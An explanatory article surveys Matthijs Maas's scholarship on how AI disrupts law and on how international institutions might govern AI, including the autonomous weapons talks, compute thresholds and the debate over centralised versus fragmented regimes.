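# Matthijs Maas on how AI disrupts law and how the world might govern AI

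## Who is Matthijs Maas, and what does he think AI law should regulate?

Matthijs Maas is a legal scholar who studies how states can govern artificial intelligence (AI) through international law and institutions. He is a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). His LawAI profile, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*, also lists him as an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. He previously worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which researches threats to humanity's survival. His CSER profile, *Matthijs Maas*, lists work on how military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe and on past cases in which states held back from a technology. He has a master's degree in international relations from Edinburgh and a doctorate in law from Copenhagen, and spent time at a Dutch security think tank and the Dutch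 embassy in Beirut.

His main work is *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025. It grew out of his Copenhagen dissertation, which he submitted in September 2020 and presented in April 2021. He shared the dissertation more widely in a 2022 post, *'Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change' (PhD dissertation)*, where he announced that he would rewrite it as a book. He thought then that most of its analysis had held up, although AI had changed a lot in two years.

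The terms "treaty" and "international regime" recur throughout his work. A treaty is a binding written agreement between states under international law. An international regime is broader and consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states come to expect of one another in one area, such as trade. The trade regime includes treaties and the habits of negotiation and dispute that have developed around them. The difference matters to Maas because he does not think that governing AI requires one comprehensive treaty. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, an interview he conducted with himself, he argues that a regime can be effective without being centralised, worldwide or formal.

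Maas's central question is how states can govern a changing technology, in a changing world, with legal tools that the technology is itself changing. He divides the problem into three kinds of change. Sociotechnical change occurs when the use of a technology alters behaviour, social relations or power. Legal change is AI's effect on international law itself, including how states make, monitor and enforce treaties. Institutional change is the shift in the overlapping regimes through which states deal with AI, which scholars call a regime complex. Maas argues that many approaches to AI governance will be too static unless they allow for all three. His more recent work on treaty-following AI, AI agents that developers would design to respect a treaty, continues his study of how AI could change law.

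Maas takes the risks of advanced AI very seriously. In *Components of Strategic Clarity*, a 2022 post, he defined "transformative AI" as systems with extreme and practically irreversible effects on the long-term course of society, including potential existential risk. In *The technology triad* (2023), Hopster and Maas wrote that AI's impact could match that of the industrial revolution, and that existing techniques would change society extensively even if progress stopped. He put the danger most starkly in *Existential risk mitigation*, a December 2022 post he labelled an unpolished draft. He wrote that bunkers or island refuges might save some people from a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but that AI risk is "relatively all-or-nothing" and no one survives a failure.

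Maas is more tentative about what to do. In a comment under *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022), he described a weakly held preference for a portfolio of more research, technical safety work, good precedents, adaptable institutions and a network of people ready to advise decision-makers. If the technical problem of aligning AI with human intentions looked extremely unlikely to be solved, he would switch to "Containing", his name for coordinated efforts to delay the most advanced AI or never build it. He gave no probability for that condition. He added that his uncertainty made him wary of far-reaching steps that are hard to reverse. His legal work shows the same preference for keeping options open.

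### Why law should aim at change

Maas says the most misused word in technology law is "technology". The reasons for regulating a new device or method lie in what people do with it and how that affects others, but lawmakers who start from the device or method tend to ask what rules it needs.

In *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change*, Maas (2021) describes two approaches to regulation that he wants to correct. Technology-centred regulation addresses AI applications one by one. Law-centred regulation starts from an existing field, such as copyright or the law of war, and asks how AI affects its doctrines. Both tend to produce silos. Maas would keep both, but wants policymakers to also ask how, when and why AI applications change society, and to use the answer to decide which issues come first, when to act and what form a rule should take.

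One argument for it is that the same problems arise in different fields of law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons and driverless cars. Both raise the question of who is liable when a machine causes harm, both can set off cascades of unforeseen accidents, and both make it harder to distinguish a thing from an actor. These problems have a common cause, but each field of law covers only the cases that fall within it, so settling the questions for weapons under the law of war leaves them open for cars.

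Focusing on novelty also distorts priorities. Liu and colleagues argue that when regulators react to each new capability, they direct their effort according to hype and shocking incidents, and may give little weight to how severe a problem is. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, similarly argues that people who focus on what is exceptional about an algorithm underestimate its continuity with familiar problems such as market power, inequality and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the body meant to oversee it.

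A close look at the object doesn't always tell a lawyer which rules apply, either. Hopster and Maas give the example of cryptocurrencies, which different regulators have classed as a currency, a security or a commodity. They say a legal system can apply its existing rules (often by analogy), extend or modify them, or write new ones. None of these options is right in every case. A rule that targets conduct can cover technologies that didn't exist when it was written. US copyright law, for example, restricts unauthorised copying "by any method now known or later developed", so a new copying machine doesn't require a new statute.

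### Four levels and six types of problem

Maas describes a "sociotechnical stack" with four levels to distinguish the things that people lump together as "AI". The bottom level is techniques, the algorithms and methods that make machine decisions more accurate or faster. Techniques yield capabilities, which are functions that can complement or replace human performance. People use capabilities in applications, in a particular industry or domain. The top level is impacts, which are changes in behaviour, social relations and power.

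Deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings that look or sound real, fit the scheme well. The technique behind the first ones was the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fakes and the other is trained to detect them. The capability is producing images and video that viewers can hardly tell from genuine footage. Applications include forged pornography and fake speeches by politicians. The impacts include the humiliation of the people shown and a wider loss of confidence in recorded evidence.

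A rule at the bottom of the stack will often cover both too much and too little. It burdens a film studio that uses the technique harmlessly, and it fails to reach a forger who switches to a different method. The law's ultimate concern is impacts, which can outlast any one technique but are much harder to measure. An inspector can count chips or computing operations but has no comparable way to measure a decline in public trust, and by the time that decline is visible, the harm has happened. Regulators can use Maas's scheme to find the level where the reason for a law lies, but that is not always the level at which the law is easiest to enforce.

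The reason itself can take different forms. Maas sorts AI issues into six types, or "problem logics":

- ethical challenges, where a use of AI offends rights or values;
- security threats, where someone turns AI against others;
- physical safety risks, where a system fails and causes harm;
- structural changes, where AI alters the incentives or the balance of power between actors;
- common benefits, where societies would gain from AI but need to cooperate to secure or share the gains;
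- governance disruption, where AI unsettles the law or the institutions that are meant to control it.

Rayón-Viña considers this the most interesting part of the framework, because a regulator can ask which logic prevails in a case and choose instruments to match, instead of compiling another list of principles. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, can illustrate this. If the main worry is malfunction, the problem is one of safety, and testing requirements and liability rules are natural responses. If rival states rush such weapons into service because each fears the other will do so first, the problem is structural. Better testing in one country will not remove it, and the states need mutual limits, such as an arms control agreement. Someone who thinks that letting a machine decide to kill is an affront to human dignity will want a ban even if the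 weapon works perfectly. And if the law of war assumes a human decision-maker whom a court can hold responsible, the weapon disrupts governance, and lawyers must first work out who is legally responsible for what it does.

A government that is building the weapon and a campaign that wants to ban it will probably disagree about which worry should prevail. The types cannot settle that disagreement, which is political, but they can show that the two sides disagree about the problem before they start arguing about the remedy. Maas has kept the same six types since at least 2020, when he submitted a dissertation that included them, before chatbots reached a mass public.

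### The deepfake laws of 2019

Deepfakes appeared in 2017. Virginia banned their use in nonconsensual pornography in the summer of 2019. That autumn, California passed a law on deceptive audio and video in elections, and China issued rules against fake news and deepfakes online. Liu and colleagues call such laws an important step, but also cite them as an example of lawmakers responding to the most visible uses of a technology.

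Their first complaint is that deepfakes added less than the laws' focus on them implied. People could already mislead with "cheapfakes", ordinary footage that someone has cut, slowed down or put in a false context. The focus on images also drew attention away from machine-written text, which might work better for political manipulation because it is less conspicuous. The bans also didn't address the more general problem behind both, the growing power of digital technology to shape what people perceive.

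Treating the problem narrowly as fake video also encouraged narrow technical remedies, such as detection software. Liu and colleagues note that forgers had easily beaten or bypassed such detectors, and that improving fakes would shorten the useful life of the next ones. Policymakers who rely on detection are therefore badly placed to keep up with forgers.

Later experience supports part of this criticism. *The deepfake blindspot in AI governance* (2025), an essay from the London School of Economics, describes a viral clip in which a real doctor appeared to give medical advice. The doctor did not make the video and tried to contact its creator, who blocked the attempt. The debate in 2019 had focused mainly on pornography and electoral propaganda, and the clip was neither. The essay describes regulation six years later as still fragmented and reactive.

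Still, the three laws do not support Maas's view equally well. Virginia extended its existing law on "revenge porn" to cover deepfakes. That law already targeted a harm, the circulation of sexual images without consent, so extending it to a new way of inflicting that harm looks rather close to what Maas recommends. A narrow law can also protect victims while a broader one is still in committee. The case against piecemeal regulation is weaker when legislators treat a new use of AI as one instance of a harm they have already defined than when they regulate the first visible use and stop there.

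### The supercomputer limit

A technical limit becomes outdated in a different way. In the 1990s the United States used computing speed to decide which machines counted as supercomputers for its export controls, and measured it in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1991 to 85,000 by 2001. Maas traces this history in a footnote to his book and counts six revisions in under a decade.

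The new limit was about 436 times the old one, a doubling roughly every fourteen months. On average, each revision nearly tripled it. A calculation that a foreign weapons laboratory could run on a 195-MTOPS machine in 1991 was just as useful to the laboratory in 2001, but ordinary commercial computers had become so fast that an unrevised limit would have covered machines nobody meant to control.

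AI policy has a similar rule, the compute threshold, which applies special duties to a model once its training has used more than a set number of operations. In the book, Maas considers whether an AI treaty should contain one. The supercomputer record is a strong argument against fixing the number where nobody can easily change it. It is not an argument against numerical limits in general, since officials kept the rule in use by revising it. The US government could raise its own limit six times, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on each change unless they had set up a procedure for updates at the start.

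Faster chips create pressure to raise a limit, as they did in the 1990s, but better training methods can give an AI model the same abilities with less computation, so a limit meant to cover models with those abilities would then have to come down. A drafter could use general terms instead of numbers, but a rule general enough to survive technical change may be too broad to work well, and courts and officials need precision to apply it consistently. Rayón-Viña regards this as perhaps the most problematic aspect of this part of the book.

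### Who would do the analysis

This is difficult for regulators, who have to trace an application through the four levels, decide which type of problem it presents, notice when another ministry faces the same problem under a different name, and revise the rules as uses change. Rayón-Viña objects that many public administrations lack the analytical skills and coordination between sectors that this requires, especially where specialist staff are scarce and political pressure is strong.

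The objection is serious, but it favours the piecemeal approach less clearly than it first seems to. A small ministry that writes separate rules for cars, weapons, videos and chatbots also needs specialists, and may pay for the same analysis several times. Shared categories could save it work, but someone must develop them and keep them current before a small ministry can adopt them.

In his book, Maas offers a partial reply by discussing epistemic communities, networks of experts whose knowledge gives them recognised authority on a policy question. Such networks could provide the analysis to governments that cannot produce it themselves. Maas considers how they might help bring about arms control agreements for military AI, where a small group of specialists may have influence at a decisive moment. But daily regulation needs people who are available every time a new application appears,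 in countries that the leading experts may seldom visit. Rayón-Viña finds that Maas does not explain in detail how governments would build this capacity, or who would pay for the experts and oversee them. Payment is a particular problem for his approach because AI companies employ many of the people with the relevant knowledge. A regulator that depends on them for its diagnosis risks the kind of capture that a focus on sociotechnical change should help it notice.

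## How does AI disrupt international law?

AI may change the legal tools a regulator would use, even if the regulator has enough independent experts. Maas calls this legal disruption, which occurs when a technology unsettles the principles or working of a legal system. In his book, he calls the wider effect "governance disruption", one of his six types of problem. He, Hin-Yan Liu, John Danaher and three other legal scholars developed a two-stage model of legal disruption. In the first stage, a technology makes new kinds of action possible and creates problems for the law. In the second, the legal system adapts, hands some of its work to technology, or fails.

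Liu and colleagues call a technology legally disruptive only if it upsets core assumptions of the law or systematically disturbs how the law functions. Most new devices fit under existing rules. In an example they borrow from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, traffic rules apply to a car with electric windows just as they did to older cars, and nobody asks for the law to be clarified. AI could be disruptive because legal systems mostly assume that the actors are human, and so attach rights and duties to humans.

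### How one technology can unsettle the law several times

The model's first stage centers on affordances, the possibilities for action that a technology offers, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Liu and colleagues, who adapt a scheme by the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu, describe three obstacles that can keep people from using an affordance. The technology may not exist yet. It may exist, but no one has noticed a particular use for it. Or people may know about the use but hold back, for example because they think it wrong. These obstacles can disappear years apart, and each time one does, there may be a "disruptive moment", when people in the legal system come to see the technology as a legal problem.

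Military AI offers an example of each. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Advocates of autonomous weapons argue that machines could follow these rules better than soldiers do. If engineers built a weapon that could, objections based on the law of war would be much weaker. Lawyers might even have to ask whether an army that owned such weapons had a duty to use them.

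A technology can raise legal problems before anyone has built or deployed it, as soon as people see how it could be used. Once people realised that armies could send autonomous weapons into battle, lawyers began to argue about who would control them and who would answer for their mistakes. States can also act early, as they did when they banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers. But the technology they expect may never arrive. Weather-control technology, which people proposed regulating in the 1970s, never did. Liu and colleagues warn that a treaty written around one set of expected dangers may also make the law slower to deal with different ones.

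Their example of a known but unexploited use of AI is nuclear command. In 2019, two American commentators proposed connecting AI to the US nuclear force because faster attacks would leave leaders less time to decide. Serious worries about the idea stood in the way. If a government overcame them, its decision to go ahead would create new legal problems without any new invention. A regulator who watches only for technical breakthroughs would miss this kind of disruption.

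### Legal development

Legal development means adapting existing law from within. Liu and colleagues build on Maas's earlier work and on Bennett Moses's categories to describe four problems that can call for it.

The simplest problem is a gap, where no rule covers the new conduct. For example, AI analysis might let a state track a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, so this ability could be dangerous even if nobody fired a weapon. Liu and colleagues think this use of AI might need its own treaty.

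Uncertainty arises when lawyers cannot tell how existing rules apply. Autonomous weapons create this uncertainty by blurring the line between things and actors, which the rules on responsibility treat differently. Lawmakers or courts would have to clarify the definitions.

A law's scope can also be too broad or too narrow. Some scholars argue that loopholes in US company law let someone set up a limited liability company and put an AI system in control of it. The legal scholar Thomas Burri has argued that if someone founded such a company in one EU country, the others would have to recognise it as a legal person. If the courts accepted this, company law would cover something its drafters never had in mind. Laws against animal cruelty can be too narrow, since they do not protect a lifelike robot even if people are outraged to see someone abuse it.

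The fourth problem is obsolescence, which has three possible causes. First, the conduct that a law regulates may become rare. If machines largely replaced soldiers, the rules on prisoners of war would protect few people. Second, an assumption behind the law may stop being true. The human right to work assumes that economies will keep needing much of the population to work, and AI could undermine that assumption. Third, enforcement may become too costly. Deepfakes could raise the cost of human rights investigations by making recorded evidence harder to trust.

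New technology can make rules of international law obsolete, as submarines did. Early naval treaties prohibited warships from firing on civilian vessels without warning and required them to rescue survivors. The drafters assumed that warships were surface ships with room for survivors, but submarines had no room to spare. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls these outdated treaty rules "jurisprudential space junk".

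Lawmakers may not respond to any of these problems. Neglect, lobbying or deadlock can leave the law unchanged. Liu and colleagues doubt that this can last if the disruption is real, because the gap between the rules and what people do will keep growing.

### Displacement and destruction

Legal displacement means using technology to replace or automate the way law is made, applied or enforced. Automation keeps the legal rule and gives some of the work to a machine. For example, researchers have trained systems to predict judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and police can use cameras to catch and fine speeding drivers. Replacement removes the need for a rule by making the unwanted conduct impossible or difficult, such as by building a car that cannot exceed the speed limit.

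Both routes have drawbacks. Legislators often write laws on the assumption that officials will overlook some offences, so perfect enforcement could make those laws much harsher. Replacement can also happen without anyone planning it, when legislators are slow and designers' choices take the place of law. Liu and colleagues consider unplanned replacement harder to notice and harder to undo. Displacement can also lead to demands for new law. For example, if a police force adopts facial recognition to enforce existing criminal law, the public may demand new law to restrain the police.

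Legal destruction is the erosion or collapse of a body of law that cannot adapt or that states stop respecting. A law begins to erode when it clearly needs updating but regulators cannot update it. Cyberweapons are the main example. Investigators struggle to establish who launched an attack, inspectors would struggle to monitor compliance with a ban, and states are politically deadlocked. Domestic law can erode less dramatically, as when a government bans a technology, people ignore the ban, and officials relax it step by step until the law permits almost everything and remains in force only in name.

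The more extreme route is decline, in which technology helps people evade or defy the law in general. For example, researchers have designed printed patterns that can hide a person from automated surveillance cameras. Rayón-Viña reports that the book also discusses AI as an "anti-law weapon" that someone could use to undermine trust in elections or exploit the weaknesses of multilateral institutions. Decline is the most speculative part of the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that new technologies often seem to strengthen states more than the people trying to escape them.

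Liu and colleagues use drones to show how these responses can occur together. Lawmakers need to develop the law on liability, privacy and no-fly zones. Police can use drones for surveillance, which displaces older methods of enforcement. Gangs can use them to carry drugs past traditional controls, which weakens the law against smuggling. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether such effects will amplify one another or cancel out. Better police surveillance might catch the smugglers, but it could also increase the demand for privacy law.

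### What Maas predicted for international law

Maas had already applied the three responses to international law in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019). He argued that the international legal system could in principle accommodate many of AI's challenges through legal development. He thought AI might help enforce compliance, but he saw slim prospects for an "automated international law". In practice, he expected AI to be destructive to key areas of international law, because the gaps would be hard to patch and AI's strategic advantages would give powerful states less reason to join international regimes or comply with them. He concluded that particular regimes were at some risk of becoming obsolete, but he did not claim that international law as a whole would collapse.

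The two reasons reinforce each other. A parliament can close a legal gap over the objections of a company that profits from it, but a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, so the state that benefits most from a gap can stay out. States often accept limits on themselves to get their rivals to accept the same ones. A government that expects AI to put it well ahead of its rivals has less to gain from doing so.

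In *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (2021), Maas explored three ways AI could displace international law. States could automate rule-making and the arbitration of disputes, automate monitoring and enforcement, or replace legal rules with technical designs that control behaviour directly. He also listed ten roles AI could play in the international legal order. AI could be a "patch" or even a "cure" for the fragmentation of international law into separate regimes, but it could also accelerate that fragmentation or serve as an "asymmetric weapon" against the legal order.

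In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas briefly answers the question of what to automate in international law by naming the parts that are completely uncontested. He also mentions parts that avoid two practical problems. One is the trade-off between transparency and security, because a system that checks whether a state is keeping an arms agreement may need data that would expose the state's military secrets. The other is data poisoning, in which someone feeds a system false information so that it reaches the wrong conclusion.

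These conditions rule out many uses. States would most value reliable monitoring in arms control, but that is also where they have the strongest reasons to hide or falsify information. A system that checked whether governments had filed routine reports on time would raise fewer difficulties, but it would do much less for peace. AI systems have become far more capable since 2019, but this does not make states more willing to open their arsenals to inspection, so the book's position remains close to the doubts Maas expressed that year.

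### The talks on autonomous weapons

The prediction that states would struggle to fill the gaps can be compared with the case of autonomous weapons, which states have discussed for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Liu and colleagues thought autonomous weapons could plausibly fit into this structure, so a legal route was available. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the convention's November review conference as a chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

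The idea had wide support. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed such negotiations before the meeting, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Halfway through the week, 98 states favoured binding rules, by the campaign's own count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

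*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so the account is not neutral, but it is precise about the wording. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark language they have not agreed on. Supporters then gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" this instrument and that it would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

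States agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether it would be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to start formal negotiations to Russia. Løvold blames the United States as well, for weakening the text earlier in the process. ABC News reports that both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favourably.

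This is close to what Maas predicted. Lawyers had a way to fill the gap, most governments that took a position seem to have wanted to use it, and countries building the weapons blocked it. The consensus rule explains part of the result. In a comment on Løvold's article, a reader named Paul Hannon blamed the veto for the convention's failure to achieve anything of substance since 1995. But that same year, states added a ban on blinding lasers to the convention. A veto matters most when some state wants a weapon enough to block a ban, and military powers appear to want autonomous weapons much more than they wanted blinding lasers, which supports Maas's point about incentives.

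The talks are much weaker evidence that AI is destroying existing law. States failed to add a rule, but the law of war still applies to any army that uses an autonomous weapon. One negotiation also can't separate the effect of AI from the general hostility between major powers, which might have wrecked talks on another weapon too. Evidence of erosion would have to come from how states behave in war, for example if armies used autonomous weapons unlawfully and no commander was held accountable. That evidence may take time to appear, because activists say armies have so far used drones that strike targets independently only in select instances.

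The outcome could also change. States have until 2028 to produce their instrument. Løvold argues that governments serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would show that international law can still develop in response to AI, but it would do less to restrain autonomous weapons if the countries that build them refused to join.

### Vague terms and missing winners

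One objection to the model's key phrase, "disruptive moment", is that it is hard to say how much trouble makes a technology disruptive. Another is that many legal problems build up over years. Liu and colleagues raise both objections themselves and answer that every model simplifies. They call a moment disruptive when the existing legal toolkit seems inadequate, which depends on the context and the people affected. Sometimes people may realise at a single point that the old legal order no longer works, as perhaps happened with nuclear weapons. In other cases the problem grows until it is too large to overlook.

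That answer works for sorting past cases but does not help much with prediction. Liu and colleagues admit that they need more detail to identify a disruptive moment as it happens, and that their model does not show which conditions favour one response over another. Since they also allow for mixed responses and for no response at all, almost any outcome would fit the model. Maas's 2019 article is more useful here because he made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

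Rayón-Viña finds the book's diagnosis of governance disruption very clear but thinks the book deals only tangentially with who gains and loses from each reform. She also thinks Maas says less about why those who benefit from opacity or rapid change would voluntarily accept limits.

Maas addresses this in general terms. His 2019 prediction depends on the incentives of powerful states, and the joint paper notes that a technology can resist regulation because it empowers some groups much more than others. The Geneva talks show why more detail would help. Someone can classify the result as failed legal development without knowing anything about Russia or the United States, but a diplomat who hopes for a better result in 2028 needs to know what each government expects to gain from these weapons, which companies and military services support them, and what either country would accept in return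 for limits.

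## Does the world need one AI institution or many?

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons can take the issue to another forum because no single body governs AI. AI governance is a regime complex, a set of three or more international regimes that deal with the same issue, overlap in membership and can interfere with each other.

Centralisation is the degree to which one global body coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Its opposite is fragmentation, a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Most issues fall between the two. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while states protect the environment through hundreds of separate agreements.

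In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of such regimes to ask which arrangement would suit AI. Peter Cihon was then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Luke Kemp was at CSER. They did not propose a particular body, but a central institution could, for example, cover AI's most dangerous military uses or the computing hardware that developers need. Some experts thought AI too varied for any single regulator. Cihon and colleagues replied that energy and the environment are also hard to define, yet governments have ministries for both. The comparison is limited because a cabinet can settle a dispute between two ministries, but nobody has that authority over international bodies.

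### Power and cost

Political power is the first argument for centralisation. The WTO's authority is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Cihon and colleagues argue that a strong AI body could influence other institutions in the same way. But if that body existed mainly to promote commerce, it could discourage safety rules that other institutions would otherwise have adopted.

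Without a central authority, two regimes can work against each other for decades. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, states encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These are potent greenhouse gases, so the switch created a problem for the climate regime. States did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016, when they amended the Montreal Protocol itself. This shows that states can resolve a conflict between regimes without a central authority, though very slowly.

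Centralisation could also reduce duplicated work and expense. Overlapping environmental agreements require separate meetings, reports and secretariats, and poorer states struggle to keep up. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI governance. Simultaneous meetings in different parts of the world strained civil society groups, and each organisation needed its own machine-learning experts, who were scarce.

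### Slow negotiations and brittle institutions

Negotiations among many parties are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months, about eleven times as long, to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of adding parties, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO.

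The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. An AI treaty on that timetable would take eleven years. Cihon and colleagues also note that states find it hard to centralise control of a new technology when a few of them have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both conditions hold for AI.

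A central body can also be brittle once it exists. Critics accused the World Health Organization of undue corporate influence during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, though fragmentation doesn't reliably prevent capture, because a rich company or state can afford to lobby in every forum. Fragmentation offers clearer protection against institutional failure, since several separate institutions are unlikely to fail all at once, while the public failure of a flagship AI body could discredit later and better proposals.

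Cihon and colleagues think brittleness is avoidable. States can schedule regular renegotiations, let an institution add new parts, or write rules that expire unless someone renews them.

### Wide membership or strict rules

Negotiators often have to choose between breadth (many members) and depth (demanding rules). They limited the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the US president could join without Senate approval. This weakened the agreement for all the other parties, and the United States still withdrew.

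This dilemma is especially serious for a central AI body, whose main appeal is that it would be both powerful and universal. The countries that lead in AI are among those most averse to limits on military technology. One alternative is to split a subject into smaller treaties, so that a major power could, for example, accept testing standards for autonomous weapons but reject limits on their use. That would produce some rules sooner, but perhaps only the ones that constrain powerful states least.

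### Choosing the forum

Fragmentation allows forum shopping, in which a state or other actor takes an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give it the result it wants. When a UN trade and development body tried to address intellectual property, developed countries moved the issue to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

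Weaker actors can use forum shopping too. Campaigners and sympathetic states took the issue of anti-personnel landmines out of the CCW, the convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, and achieved a ban in the Ottawa Treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Cihon and colleagues therefore say forum shopping can help or hurt AI governance.

Rayón-Viña reports that critics argue fragmentation mainly serves powerful states and widens inequality between countries. The record of forum shopping and the cost of attending many meetings both support this argument. But a central body can also serve the powerful. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO all had American backing, and Cihon and colleagues suggest that they may simply have given state power an institutional form. A small country would gain from a central AI body only if the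 voting rules gave it real influence.

A central body makes contradictory mandates less likely, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate their policies by themselves. For example, GATT and many regional and sectoral trade treaties eventually came together in the WTO, after decades of delay. Some scholars favour "polycentric" governance, in which many centres of authority try different policies and learn from one another. This approach is harder for AI in one respect, because a rule on computing power affects nearly every use of the technology, whichever body adopts it.

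### What the 2020 paper concluded

Cihon and colleagues concluded that the effect of centralisation depends on the exact design of the central institution. A well-designed centralised regime that covers a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in an inadequate structure might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also concluded that fragmentation will probably persist for now, and that it should be monitored closely to see whether the fragmented system is organising itself or is inadequate.

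They proposed monitoring three things. "Conflict" is the extent to which different bodies' principles and rules contradict one another. "Coordination" is the steps those bodies take to work together. "Catalyst" is whether the regime complex is filling gaps in governance on its own initiative. Researchers could track these by surveying experts, mapping the links between institutions and using software to compare their documents. However, the test doesn't include a standard for passing or a date by which a failing system should give way to a central one.

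### A broad treaty first

In 2023, Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, another lawyer affiliated with LawAI, surveyed possible AI institutions. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts 47 proposals in the survey. Most of them did not analyse how to design the treaty. Villalobos and Maas addressed that question in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), which recommended a framework convention.

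Under the framework convention approach, states first agree on a broad treaty with objectives, general duties, a secretariat and regular meetings of the parties. They then negotiate protocols, which are additional treaties with detailed obligations. The UN climate convention of 1992 is a well-known example. Under a piecemeal approach, states write a separate treaty for each problem and create no process for the next one.

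Villalobos and Maas feared that AI governance would split. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety while protecting their lead, and China might gather excluded countries around a rival treaty on sharing AI's benefits. A framework convention could cover both safety and benefit sharing in vague terms and leave the details for later, when governments would know more about the technology. It would also guarantee states a seat in future negotiations.

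The disadvantage of starting with a framework convention and adding protocols later is delay. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. In the ozone regime, however, the Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after the Vienna Convention. Some states may also join the convention and then refuse the protocols, which would give the impression of comprehensive regulation when there is little.

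Villalobos and Maas therefore propose a hybrid. The first treaty would contain strict rules where states already agree and vague commitments elsewhere, with checks on compliance from the start. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste worked this way, setting detailed rules on transport and leaving liability to a later protocol. An AI convention might ban highly advanced systems that could make long-range plans or that people could easily misuse. It could also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance.

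The hybrid would reduce the delay, but it moves the hardest bargaining to the beginning. Governments choose framework conventions largely because they can't yet agree on details, and a ban on certain advanced systems is a very contentious detail. The CCW is itself a framework convention with protocols, yet its consensus rule still hampered the talks on autonomous weapons. Maas (2024) recommended majority voting for an AI regime in *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the slides for an April 2024 talk. That would prevent any one member from vetoing the regime's decisions, but a government that expected to lose important votes might not join.

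### Has Maas changed his mind?

Rayón-Viña reads *Architectures of Global AI Governance* as favouring many institutions because they are more flexible and adapt better to rapid technical change. In his own account of the book, Maas makes the weaker claim that a regime can work without being centralised. According to the official abstract, on the Institute for Law & AI's *OUP Book* page, the book traces the regime complex and also offers "scaffolding for new institutions".

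His other work from the period leans further towards unity. Villalobos and Maas listed a unitary regime, instead of a fragmented one, among the advantages of a framework convention. Like the 2020 paper, the April 2024 slides say that the considerations "can cut both ways", but the roadmap in the slides includes a complex binding treaty under a main international organisation. It also allows for two or more institutions that coordinate closely.

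Maas still expects many institutions, but since 2020 he has become more willing to say how states could bind them together. A framework convention could do this by setting common principles in one treaty while keeping separate protocols that change at different speeds. By 2024 his expectation was common. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many people foresaw overlapping institutions, and that the UN's advisory body on AI presumed there would be more than one.

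The book ends its analysis of institutions with five steps for studying and steering a regime complex, which Maas had already set out in *'Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change' (PhD dissertation)*:

1. Examine the origins of a regime and whether it is politically viable.
2. Map the institutions that already exist and how they connect.
3. Track whether they are becoming more fragmented or more integrated.
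4. Assess what this does to their effectiveness and legitimacy.
5. Choose strategies to make the whole system more effective, resilient and coherent.

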